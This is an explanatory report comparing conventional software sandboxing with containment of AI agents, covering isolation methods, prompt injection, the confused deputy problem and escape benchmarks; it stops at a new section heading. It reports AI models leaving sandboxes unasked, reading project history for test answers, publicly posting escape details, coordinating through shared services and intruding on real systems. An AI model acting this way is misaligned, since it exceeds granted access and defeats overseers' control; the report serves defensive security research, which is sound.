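# Containment and sandboxing of AI systems compared with conventional software

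## What does a sandbox do for ordinary software?

In computer security, a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and networks that code inside it can reach. Web browsers, phones and cloud services have long relied on sandboxes. Developers now also put AI systems in them because these systems can run commands, edit files and open web pages with little supervision. Sandboxing is one form of containment, the wider term for all technical limits on what an AI system can reach or change. Most containment methods come directly from ordinary software, as does much of what engineers know about their weaknesses.

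People run code they do not trust because they could otherwise run hardly any. A programmer who installs one package from a public registry often gets dozens more written by strangers. Cloud companies take this further. Amazon's Lambda service runs short programs for hundreds of thousands of customers, and *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains that the economics depend on putting unrelated customers' programs on the same machines. A server with a terabyte of memory can hold about 8,000 of the smallest programs. Customers may submit any Linux program, so Amazon's engineers treat them all as untrusted and rely on isolation between them.

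### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who gives data to a program that belongs to someone else. Even if the operating system keeps the program away from the customer's other files, the program can still do harm in two ways. It may do its job badly, in which case the customer has the wrong output as evidence and can ask for compensation. Or it may pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer will generally never find out. Lampson called the task of preventing that leak the confinement problem.

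Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program can save the data in a file that its owner can open, or send the owner a message. Less obviously, if the owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, the program can encode a few bits of the data in the amount. The program can also switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which changes how fast the machine runs for everybody else, so a second program can read a message from the slowdowns. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for carrying information. It is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code will get a message through as long as the program has any effect on the machine.

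The complete solution would be to forbid the program from calling any other program. Lampson dismissed this as impractical because the ban would have to include the operating system. A looser rule lets a confined program call others if those are also confined or if the customer trusts them. The operating system has to be trusted, so its designers must find and block every channel that runs through it. Blocking covert channels can mean deliberately slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. Lampson conceded that this might be very inefficient. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much information the channel can carry.

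Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explained why it is so hard to show that a system is secure. The system must prevent all unauthorized use, so proving it secure means showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. Because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they offered eight design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Least privilege requires that a program get only the access its task needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation requires that the system check every access to every object, including during start-up, shutdown and recovery, and not rely on an earlier check after permissions have changed. Without complete mediation, a program could bypass the limits set under least privilege. A sandbox is meant to apply both principles by giving the code inside it few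 permissions and enforcing them with checks the code cannot avoid.

### Kinds of isolation and what they cost

Sandboxes differ mainly in what they share with the host, the computer and operating system they run on. The most important part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs reach these through requests to the kernel, called system calls, and a flaw in how the kernel handles a system call can give a program control of the whole machine.

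The table below lists kinds of isolation in the conventional order, from weakest to strongest. The start-up time for full virtual machines comes from Agache and colleagues, and the others come from Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*. Wang and Zheng report start-up benchmarks only for their own tool and for Docker, the best-known container software, so the other figures are rough.

| Kind of isolation | What it shares with the host | Start-up time | Main inconvenience |
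|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel | 6–30 ms | Someone must write rules to suit each program |
| Container | The kernel | about 300 ms | Someone must build and maintain images |
| Container with a user-space kernel (gVisor) | The kernel, but only through a small set of calls | about 200 ms | Some programs do not run, and file-heavy ones slow down |
| MicroVM | The hardware and the hypervisor | about 100 ms | Few devices; the processor must support virtualization |
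| Full virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor | seconds | Each one ties up memory and needs its own operating system |
| Disconnected machine | Nothing | not applicable | People carry every file and update across by hand |

A process sandbox is a set of rules that the host's kernel applies to one ordinary program, limiting it to specified resources such as certain folders and a network port. It adds little overhead. Wang and Zheng's tool adds about 5 milliseconds to start-up and did not measurably slow a database running inside it. But the program still sends its system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the computer. The developers of gVisor, a sandbox that began at Google, describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of scope and recommend a microVM for hostile code from many customers.

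A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs, while sharing the host's kernel. Operators can restrict a container further by blocking system calls, but a program that needs a blocked call will break. Agache and colleagues note that a trivial Linux program uses 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224. Containers can also be slow, at least for short jobs. In Wang and Zheng's test, Docker took roughly 44 times as long as their process sandbox to run a one-line command, and a database running in Docker reached about 76% of its normal speed. Whether containers can confine AI models is a separate question. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this by running each container inside a hardened virtual machine.

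gVisor keeps the container but puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is a from-scratch rewrite of much of Linux, and it runs as an ordinary program (in "user space", hence the name). It handles the confined program's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls of its own to the real kernel. An attacker would need a flaw in each of the two kernels, and they have no code in common. The price depends heavily on the job. Pure computation runs at normal speed. Simple system calls take about twice as long, according to the AI company Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, and programs that open and close files constantly can run 10 to 200 times slower. For software that spends its time waiting for an AI model, hardly any of this shows. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, gives a delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds for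 opening a network connection through gVisor, against 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for the model to answer.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor separates it from the host, so a flaw in the inner kernel does not directly endanger the outer one. But hypervisors and the programs that imitate disks, screens and network cards are also software, and can have flaws too. QEMU, a widely used program of this kind, can imitate more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines of code. Amazon's engineers replaced it with Firecracker, which has about 50,000 lines and supports only a few devices. Firecracker runs microVMs, stripped-down virtual machines that each start in under 125 milliseconds and add less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead. It cannot run Windows without significant changes.

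The conventional ranking by strength therefore looks doubtful near the top. A full virtual machine has the same kind of boundary as a microVM but far more code that could contain a flaw. Its advantage is compatibility with almost any software. Anthropic's guide rates the strength of both gVisor and virtual machines as "excellent" if set up correctly.

Programs in all of these arrangements still share a processor, so something like Lampson's covert channels remains. Agache and colleagues state that no single layer can stop every leak of this type. On its Firecracker machines, Amazon turns off a processor feature that lets two programs run on one core at the same time, even though this reduces capacity. Firecracker itself does not address signals in power use or temperature, so operators have to handle those elsewhere.

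A physically disconnected machine has its own processor and no network connection. Saltzer and Schroeder remarked that a user whom the system isolates completely might as well have a private computer, which is what a disconnected machine provides. In normal use, files get in and results get out only when people carry them. This isolation is impractical for most purposes, because a program that needs the network cannot do its job.

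The software that runs a particular programming language, such as the JavaScript engine in a browser, can also isolate the programs it runs. This kind of isolation does not fit on the scale. Amazon ruled it out for Lambda because customers can write their programs in any language.

Inconvenience may affect whether people use a sandbox more than speed does, although comparisons like these focus mostly on speed. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of AI coding agents, which write and run code on a programmer's own machine. Only 26 ran the agent in a sandbox, and 35 had never tried one. Among the 33 who had, eight complained about getting networking to work, eight about having to set everything up again from scratch, and seven about sharing files with the host. Prasakis recruited people informally, through professional contacts and a university course, and treats the numbers as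 anecdotal. Still, a third of the sample worked in security, so I expect the general public to use sandboxes less.

### A program that resizes pictures

A program that shrinks pictures, for example, needs to read one input folder and write to one output folder. It doesn't need the network, other programs or the rest of the disk. Someone can write these permissions down before the program runs, starting from no access and adding the two folders, perhaps with a cap on memory so that a huge picture can't freeze the computer.

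Now suppose that a malformed picture exploits a bug in the program and lets an attacker's code take over. That code can read the pictures in the input folder and ruin the ones in the output folder. As long as the sandbox works, it cannot send anything out or touch the owner's other files. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage a system could do with the access it has. Here the blast radius is the two folders. Data could still leak in principle through the output folder, which is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, because whatever the program writes there goes wherever the owner later sends the pictures.

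A process sandbox is probably enough if the pictures are the owner's own. If strangers upload them to a server that also holds other people's data, a separate kernel is worth having, and it adds little overhead here because resizing is mostly computation, with a few large reads and writes. gVisor's *Performance Guide* describes a similar job, converting a 27-megabyte video, and reports that file handling is less of a problem for it than for a web server that serves many small files. Most of the guide's tests used an older and slower method of intercepting system calls than the current default.

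The permissions also stay correct. The program needs the same two folders for the thousandth picture as for the first, and if it tries to open a network connection, its owner knows something has gone wrong.

### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop in which it chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, illustrate the loop with a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The model only produces output, and the ordinary software around it, called the harness, acts on that output. The harness first sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a command, open a page or use another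 service. In this example, the first call requests the weather data. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which then requests a spreadsheet containing the figures. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

Pirch and colleagues compare this arrangement to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user, tool calls as system calls and the harness as the kernel. On that view, the harness is the natural place for complete mediation. But the harness checks only the request, and one permitted command can start a program that takes many further actions. A sandbox limits what that program can reach, which is why *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes running an agent in a container, gVisor or a microVM as the confinement problem applied to agents. A controlled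 boundary also makes an agent's failures easier to diagnose and undo, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of harness design.

Two places may need isolation. One is the group of servers that hold and run the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A breach there could let someone copy the model. The other is the environment where tool calls take effect, with its files, programs and network connections. The two can be on different machines. AISI's testing software, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it when the model requests them. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a similar split for a commercial service, in which the harness runs separately from the sandbox to keep the customer's passwords and keys away from the code an agent runs. Most of what follows concerns the environment where tool calls take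 effect.

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. For example, an agent that opens a software project might find, in the project's description, an instruction to send the user's files to an outside address.

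## Why might an AI agent need tighter isolation than ordinary software?

A sandbox suits a picture-resizing program because the owner can list everything the program needs before it starts and treat anything else it tries to do as a sign of trouble. An agent's needs depend on the request and on what it reads while working, and an unexpected action may be how it gets the job done. Owners therefore tend to give agents more access than the job requires, and are less likely to notice when something goes wrong.

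### Three sources of risk

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) traces the security risks of agents to three sources. The first is user misuse, in which a person directs the agent to do harm, either out of malice or because they don't understand the command. The second is model misbehavior, in which the agent does harm that nobody requested. The third is outside attackers, who reach the agent through its files, tools or network connection, using prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

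Ordinary software and AI agents both face careless users and outside attackers. Bugs are the nearest equivalent to model misbehavior, but fixing them normally makes a program safer. Anthropic argues that improving a model has a mixed effect, because a stronger model misreads fewer situations and makes fewer obvious errors but is also better at reaching its goal in ways its developers did not foresee, often by avoiding a limit that nobody had spelled out. Claude models have left a sandbox to complete a task, and have looked through a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic cites cases like these but gives no rates, so it is hard to tell whether unexpected methods are becoming more common or only more impressive. Claude's access has certainly grown. In 2025 Anthropic would have refused to give it enough access to take down an internal service, but a year later such access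 was routine.

### Permissions nobody can list in advance

The developer of a phone app picks its permissions from a fixed list. This works because the app does a fixed job, and anyone who doubts that it needs the camera can check its code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has no such developer and no fixed code, only a request in everyday language. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on item 745 in a project-management site that the work is finished. The agent should have access only to that page and its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same item, which requires reading but not writing. Clearing the agent's context (the text it has accumulated so far) and working out new permissions would be secure, but the agent would lose its earlier work. If it keeps the context,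 somebody has to choose the new permissions while the context still contains text from an untrusted page.

Programs had more authority than they needed before AI agents existed. In *The Structure of Authority*, Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) used the example of Solitaire, which needs little more than a window and a file for saving the score but runs with its user's full authority. They wrote that a sandbox with a fixed list of permissions is safer, but that the least authority a program needs changes as it runs, and nobody knows it beforehand. Adding permissions one at a time produces "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes". They proposed that the user's request should also grant the permission. By giving a copying program two open files, a user both specifies what to copy and permits the copying, so the program needs no access to the rest of the disk. This works when the request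 names the files, but a request such as "File my expenses" doesn't specify which files are needed.

Developers are tempted to give an agent every tool at the start because flexibility is what makes agents useful, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. One common type of access key gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can reach. Summarizing one project's open issues takes only two read-only tools. A narrower key would fit that task, but the next task might be to repair some code. Ordinary scripts also tend to have excess permissions. The paper cites an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, which found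 that 99.8% of these scripts had more permissions than they needed.

Agents may be easier to restrict than people. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that a program can read, so software can work out the permissions when someone assigns the task, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends that permissions adjust as the task evolves. However, requests are often vague, and an attacker who can influence a request can also widen the permissions derived from it.

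### An agent that files expense claims

An employee might ask an agent to file last month's expense claims and pay a supplier's invoice. The agent would need access to the employee's mailbox, a folder of receipts, and a payment site where it acts under the employee's login, while the picture program needed only two folders.

An AI agent searching a mailbox for receipts can probably read every message, including those about salaries and medical appointments, because nobody knows beforehand which messages contain receipts. Strangers can add text to the mailbox at any time by sending an email. If a hotel sent a link instead of the receipt, the agent also needs access to a website that nobody thought to put on its list of allowed sites.

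It is harder still to write a rule for the payment. *Trident* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, uses a similar example in which only an email names the payee, so nobody can finish writing the rule "may pay this company" until the agent has read the email. *Trident* proposes fixing the form of the rule beforehand and filling in the name later. The rule might allow one payment of at most $2,500 to a supplier already on file. An attacker could still cause one wrong payment, but only to a known supplier.

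The picture program could do harm only within its two folders. The expense agent can do harm across the whole mailbox and through anything the payment site allows, unless somebody sets a limit like the one in *Trident*. It also holds private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out. Parkinson and colleagues stress that this combination is dangerous even when each tool call looks harmless by itself. The expense agent also opens network connections all the time, so a connection is not the warning sign it was for the picture program.

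A stronger sandbox would do little about most of this. Running the agent's code in a microVM protects the employee's computer, but the mailbox and the money are elsewhere, and the agent has permission to access them.

### Text that acts as instructions

A malformed picture can do harm only if the program resizing it has a bug. Conventional systems keep instructions and data apart, and engineers can usually fix them when they don't. A processor can mark a region of memory as holding either data or code, but not both. A database can accept a customer's input separately from the command that uses it, so it never runs the input as a command.

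In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fixed in the way SQL injection can be. A language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no separate place for instructions. Developers can train a model to give the user's words priority, or mark which parts of the text are data. These measures make prompt injection less likely to work, but they do not create a boundary between instructions and data. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, describe the same weakness in agents, where the user's request, documents and tool outputs all enter one channel with equal influence over what the agent does next.

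An agent would be much less useful if it ignored every instruction outside the user's request. For example, it learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, and if an item it is summarizing in a project depends on another, it may do well to summarize both. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to web pages, which load extra code from other sites while they run. Browsers restrict where that code may come from and what it can access, but agents have no reliable way to establish where an instruction came from.

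Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent every attack, because the data must still influence a model that acts on it. In the expense example, an attacker could send a false invoice that contains no instructions.

### The confused deputy problem

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, at a company that sold time on its machines. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing file. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the billing records were lost.

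The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, which are references that identify a file and also carry permission to use it. If users had needed to hand over a capability and not just a name, this user would have had none to give for the billing file.

An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its user's authority is in a similar position to the compiler. The payment site receives the same request whether the user wanted the payment or a line in an email caused it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A programmer could fix the compiler by making it keep its two sources of authority apart, but nobody knows how to make a model do this reliably.

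Sometimes the user supplies the harmful instruction. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude with a prompt that looked like routine work but also asked Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards in the model are meant to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The exercise used only one prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such tricks work in general.

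An agent can misuse its authority without being attacked. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent that canceled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class. The agent used legitimate access, and no sandbox would have prevented the mistake. The booking service controlled which functions the agent could call but did not check whose reservation it was canceling. CoSAI recommends treating an agent as an insider threat because of its access, regardless of intent.

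### What happens at a blocked step

An ordinary program that lacks a permission usually reports an error and perhaps tries the same thing again. An agent receives the error as text and uses it to choose its next action.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under increasingly strict limits. The strictest level allowed connections only to a fixed list of 205 internet domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. The researchers did not tell the agents about the limits, so the agents saw only the resulting errors. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The share of runs that stopped early barely rose, from 2.4% to 2.7%. Most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong answers.

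The agents were especially persistent in trying to reach the network. Runs that hit the network limit recorded an average of 10.5 refusals. The researchers also read 200 restricted runs by one agent on two tasks to find out why costs had roughly tripled. In 97% of cases, the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from its source code or finding substitute data. These workarounds were legitimate because the limits were designed to leave other routes open. The study did not test whether the restrictions were secure.

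The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports a similarly harmless case. He asked Claude Fable 5 to try out a sandboxing product, but the product could not start on the machine where Claude was running. Claude recorded a "Plan B" and ran the tests on GitHub's servers, which it had access to. Willison was pleased with the result, but his request had not mentioned those servers, and someone assessing the isolation beforehand might not have counted them as part of the agent's environment.

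This persistence also makes alarms less useful. In the study by Davidovich and colleagues, about a third of the runs under the strictest limits included at least one refusal during ordinary work. A security team that investigated every refusal would spend most of its time on agents' attempts to install software.

### Many copies at once

A company may run thousands of copies of an agent. If each run has a probability *p* of causing harm and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one harmful run among *n* is:

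1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chance of failure per run, *p*, is 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, and the expected number of failures is ten. With 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 runs below 1%, *p* would have to be about one in a million. Showing that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million runs without a failure.

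Attackers can also repeat their attempts. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. If each of 100 independent attempts had exactly a 0.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 9.5% of the time. The reported rate may be lower because the 0.1% figure is rounded, or because no attempt works on some of the test cases.

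Real runs are unlikely to be independent. Copies of one model have identical weights, so an email that misleads one copy will probably mislead many. The chance of at least one failure is therefore somewhat lower than the formula suggests, but failures that do occur come in groups. Separate sandboxes do not ensure independence either. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes how agents at OpenAI turned a service shared by their sandboxes into a message board and began dividing up work.

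According to Willison, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in July 2026 and found six in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems, or about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six affected the same organization, so such runs were not spread evenly. If they had been, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of containing one.

### Test results that expire

A test of a conventional sandbox stays valid until someone changes the program or the sandbox, or discovers a new flaw. With an agent, a new model can invalidate the old result even if the sandbox and the task stay the same. Joshua Saxe, who formerly worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that the kind of test that led to OpenAI's 2026 incident had been normal for years. In his view, the models had changed and were now capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

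The security firm Trail of Bits tested virtual machines against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and concluded that a standard virtual machine is no longer enough to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. It said engineers need to reassess the quality of their sandboxes (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*).

An assessment can also go out of date during a single task. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, says that OpenAI relied on one assessment at the start of its test. A long-running agent can gain new abilities as it works, for instance by getting access to another tool, and Alabi thinks each such change should prompt a new assessment.

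### The case for treating agents as ordinary untrusted code

Computer security has always dealt with programs that might do anything, and some specialists doubt that agents require much new thinking. Pirch and colleagues note that an operating system has to stay secure even if one of its users is tricked, and they argue that a harness should likewise stay secure when an attacker manipulates the model. They examined four popular open-source agents and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. The agents also enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text. Operating systems have long kept trusted and untrusted material separate, and permission checks separate from the code they restrict, so on this view the agents' designers neglected established principles.

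Anthropic partly agrees. Its engineers note that agents "still read files, open sockets, and spawn processes", like other programs. In Anthropic's products, the standard isolation tools worked, and the failures were in parts the company had built itself.

Several experts pointed to weak safeguards in OpenAI's 2026 incident. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believes that a freely available model from 2025 could have done something similar on most networks, and that the incident surprised only people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University, told Live Science that people had designed the test, relaxed some of the usual controls and underestimated the model. But Lawfare noted that OpenAI's own disclosure describes neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox.

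Part of the disagreement is over whether the model belongs to the trusted computing base, the set of components that have to work correctly for a system to be secure. Christodorescu and colleagues think it does in many agents. They warn that if a component blocks forbidden actions 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the 1% it misses. Pirch and colleagues exclude the model. This is sound as long as the harness permits only actions that would be acceptable however badly the model chose. The picture program's two folders meet that standard. But an employee who lets an agent work out which supplier to pay is relying on the model's choice, because an operating system can stop one user from spending another's money but can't stop a user from paying the wrong person.

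The old principles therefore work well for protecting the host but less well for protecting whatever the agent is allowed to use. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established techniques can address many of the flaws they found, but that some agent abilities remain insecure by design.

### Differences of kind and of degree

| | Ordinary software | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data acts as instructions only if there is a bug | Any text the model reads may act as an instruction | Kind |
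| Permissions | Someone can usually list them before the program runs | They depend on the request and on what the agent reads | Mostly degree |
| Behavior at a blocked step | Reports an error or repeats the attempt | Looks for other routes | Kind compared with programs, degree compared with human intruders |
| How long a test result stays valid | Until the program or sandbox changes, or someone finds a new flaw | Also only until the model or its tools change | Degree |

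The clearest difference in kind between AI agents and ordinary software is that ordinary software has a fix for text that acts as instructions, while language models do not. As a result, the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into misusing its authority, is a standing risk for agents rather than a mistake programmers can correct.

The difference in permissions between AI agents and ordinary software is mostly one of degree. Solitaire had more authority than it needed in 2005, and nearly all of those GitHub workflows have more than they need now. The number of runs is also a difference of degree, since a server that resizes a million pictures will run into rare failures too. Tests of conventional sandboxes also go out of date, but less often.

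An AI agent's behavior when it is blocked is harder to classify than an ordinary program's. Unlike an ordinary program, an agent can respond by making a new plan, as a human intruder would. Cloud companies already design their isolation with human intruders in mind, but an agent brings the same persistence inside the sandbox on every run, even when everyone involved means well.

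## Can current models get out of a sandbox, and do they try?

An agent that keeps looking for another route endangers a sandbox only if it can get out, so researchers test ability and inclination separately. They measure ability by telling a model to escape and seeing whether it succeeds. They measure inclination by giving it ordinary work in a sandbox with a way out and seeing whether it leaves without being asked. A model that is good at escaping may never do it unasked, and one that can't defeat a sound sandbox may still be quick to leave a badly configured one.

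Futurism reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped its sandbox in a test after a simulated user told it to try. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*, it then posted information about what it had done on several obscure public websites. Nobody had asked it to do that, so the posts are some evidence of its inclinations, but they don't show whether it would have left the sandbox without the instruction.

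### Testing ability with SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether a model can break out of a container. Much open-source agent software relies on ordinary Docker containers. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that nobody had systematically measured whether models could escape them.

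To test escapes safely, the researchers run each container inside a virtual machine. They plant one known weakness, and they put a file with a secret string in the virtual machine, outside the container. They give the model a command line in the container and tell it that it has to get out and where the file is, but not what the weakness is. The model succeeds if it submits the correct string. A model that gets out of the container is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known weaknesses and separates it from the computer running the test.

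Even with this arrangement, models found four routes during development that the researchers had not planned. Two of them came from how the researchers had configured the virtual machine. The team closed all four and then read the transcripts of successful runs to look for more.

The 18 scenarios cover the software that manages groups of containers, the software that runs each container, and the host's kernel. A security expert rated their difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need. Six are at levels 1 and 2 (half an hour at most), seven are at level 3, and five are at levels 4 and 5. Two other experts rated the scenarios independently and never differed from the first by more than two levels.

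### Which models got out

The first round tested nine models, with five attempts at each scenario. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Four newer models were tested later with a limit of 100 million. The table gives overall success rates for nine of these 13 models. The rates for the newer models are calculated from the number of failures in 90 attempts, which was 14 for Mythos Preview.

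| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Token limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 2.5 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 2.5 million |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 2.5 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 2.5 million |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 2.5 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 84% | 100 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 | about 65% each | 100 million |

Success depended heavily on difficulty. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of attempts at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Their overall rates were about 50%, so they must have escaped in nearly every attempt at the six easiest scenarios. These easy scenarios matter most in practice because they reproduce configuration mistakes that AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes as common in developers' tools, improvised tests and early versions of agents.

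Each tenfold increase in the number of tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so a model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one. Many attempts in the first round cost about a dollar each, so anyone who wants a model to escape can pay for many attempts.

In another version of the test, the researchers told the model what the weakness was. Opus 4.5 then succeeded about twice as often on the hard scenarios, while GPT-5's success rate hardly changed. Finding the weakness seems to have been a large part of the difficulty for Opus 4.5.

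Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, about two weeks after AISI presented the benchmark. The model escaped from every scenario at least once, including the five that no earlier model had escaped. The sandbox crashed in all 14 of its failed runs, typically because the model had broken it while trying to get out. The newer models had 40 times as many tokens, so the table overstates how much the models themselves improved. Marchand and colleagues consider the public scenarios saturated, meaning they can no longer measure improvement in later models. AISI keeps a private set of scenarios for its own tests.

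A low score can reflect reluctance as well as a lack of ability. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts, and refusals appeared in 46% of all its attempts, often with a request for proof of authorization. Some of its failures may therefore come from reluctance, and someone who got around it might get a higher score. The Claude models in the first round almost never refused, so their scores are probably closer to their full ability.

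SandboxEscapeBench shows that a container with a known weakness will not reliably hold a capable model that tries to escape. It does not show how often real containers have such weaknesses, or whether a correctly configured and fully updated one would hold. The conditions also favored the model, because nobody was watching it and it started with the information that a way out existed. In a real deployment, a crashed sandbox would probably attract attention and end the attempt. However, the agents were simple and had no web search, so better-equipped ones might do better. The tests did not cover escapes through the hypervisor. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes how, in August 2026, a model with strong hacking skills escaped from an off-the-shelf virtual machine three times but did not escape from a minimal microVM in the time allowed.

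### Testing inclination with Siren

Anthropic built a test called Siren to find out what models do when they could leave a sandbox but haven't been told to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, November 2026) reports the results. Each scenario gives Claude a routine job in software development or operations, inside a sandbox that the researchers have deliberately weakened. Each scenario also has something outside the sandbox that would help with the job, such as a password, a file or an imitation of an internet service.

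Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that the test uses 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, the same for every model. Many scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. None includes an instruction or permission to leave the sandbox. As in SandboxEscapeBench, a second, stronger sandbox surrounds the weak one.

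According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the results distinguish three kinds of behavior: reaching outside the sandbox or trying to, using what the model finds there, and using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Anthropic calls the third kind misaligned use.

Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards that its products include. The four newest, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, and went on to misaligned use between 2% and 8% of the time when they did. Their overall rates of misaligned use were 0.6% to 1.6%, or between 10 and 30 scenarios each, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

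Results were similar in a separate set of more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and just over 3% for both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic does not fully know what caused the improvement. 杨 reports that the company's researchers think training on examples and practice tasks about respecting boundaries may have helped.

How reassuring this is depends on what lies outside the sandbox. Looking at a harmless configuration file and leaving it alone does no damage, but reading a patient's medical record is already a breach of confidentiality. For a sandbox built to keep the agent away from such data, the 21% to 32% matters more than the 0.6% to 1.6%.

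Pressure mattered less than the wording of the instructions. Removing the deadlines and warnings changed how often models reached outside by at most 6 percentage points. In five of the six models, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points when the researchers cut wording that put the model in charge of its machine, or that asked for a thorough search and an account of everything it had looked at. That is a large drop compared with average rates of 21% to 32%. "Inclination" is therefore a slightly misleading word for some of these cases, because a model told to search everywhere may be following its instructions too literally when it searches somewhere it shouldn't. However, people who deploy agents often write instructions like that.

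### When a model suspects a test

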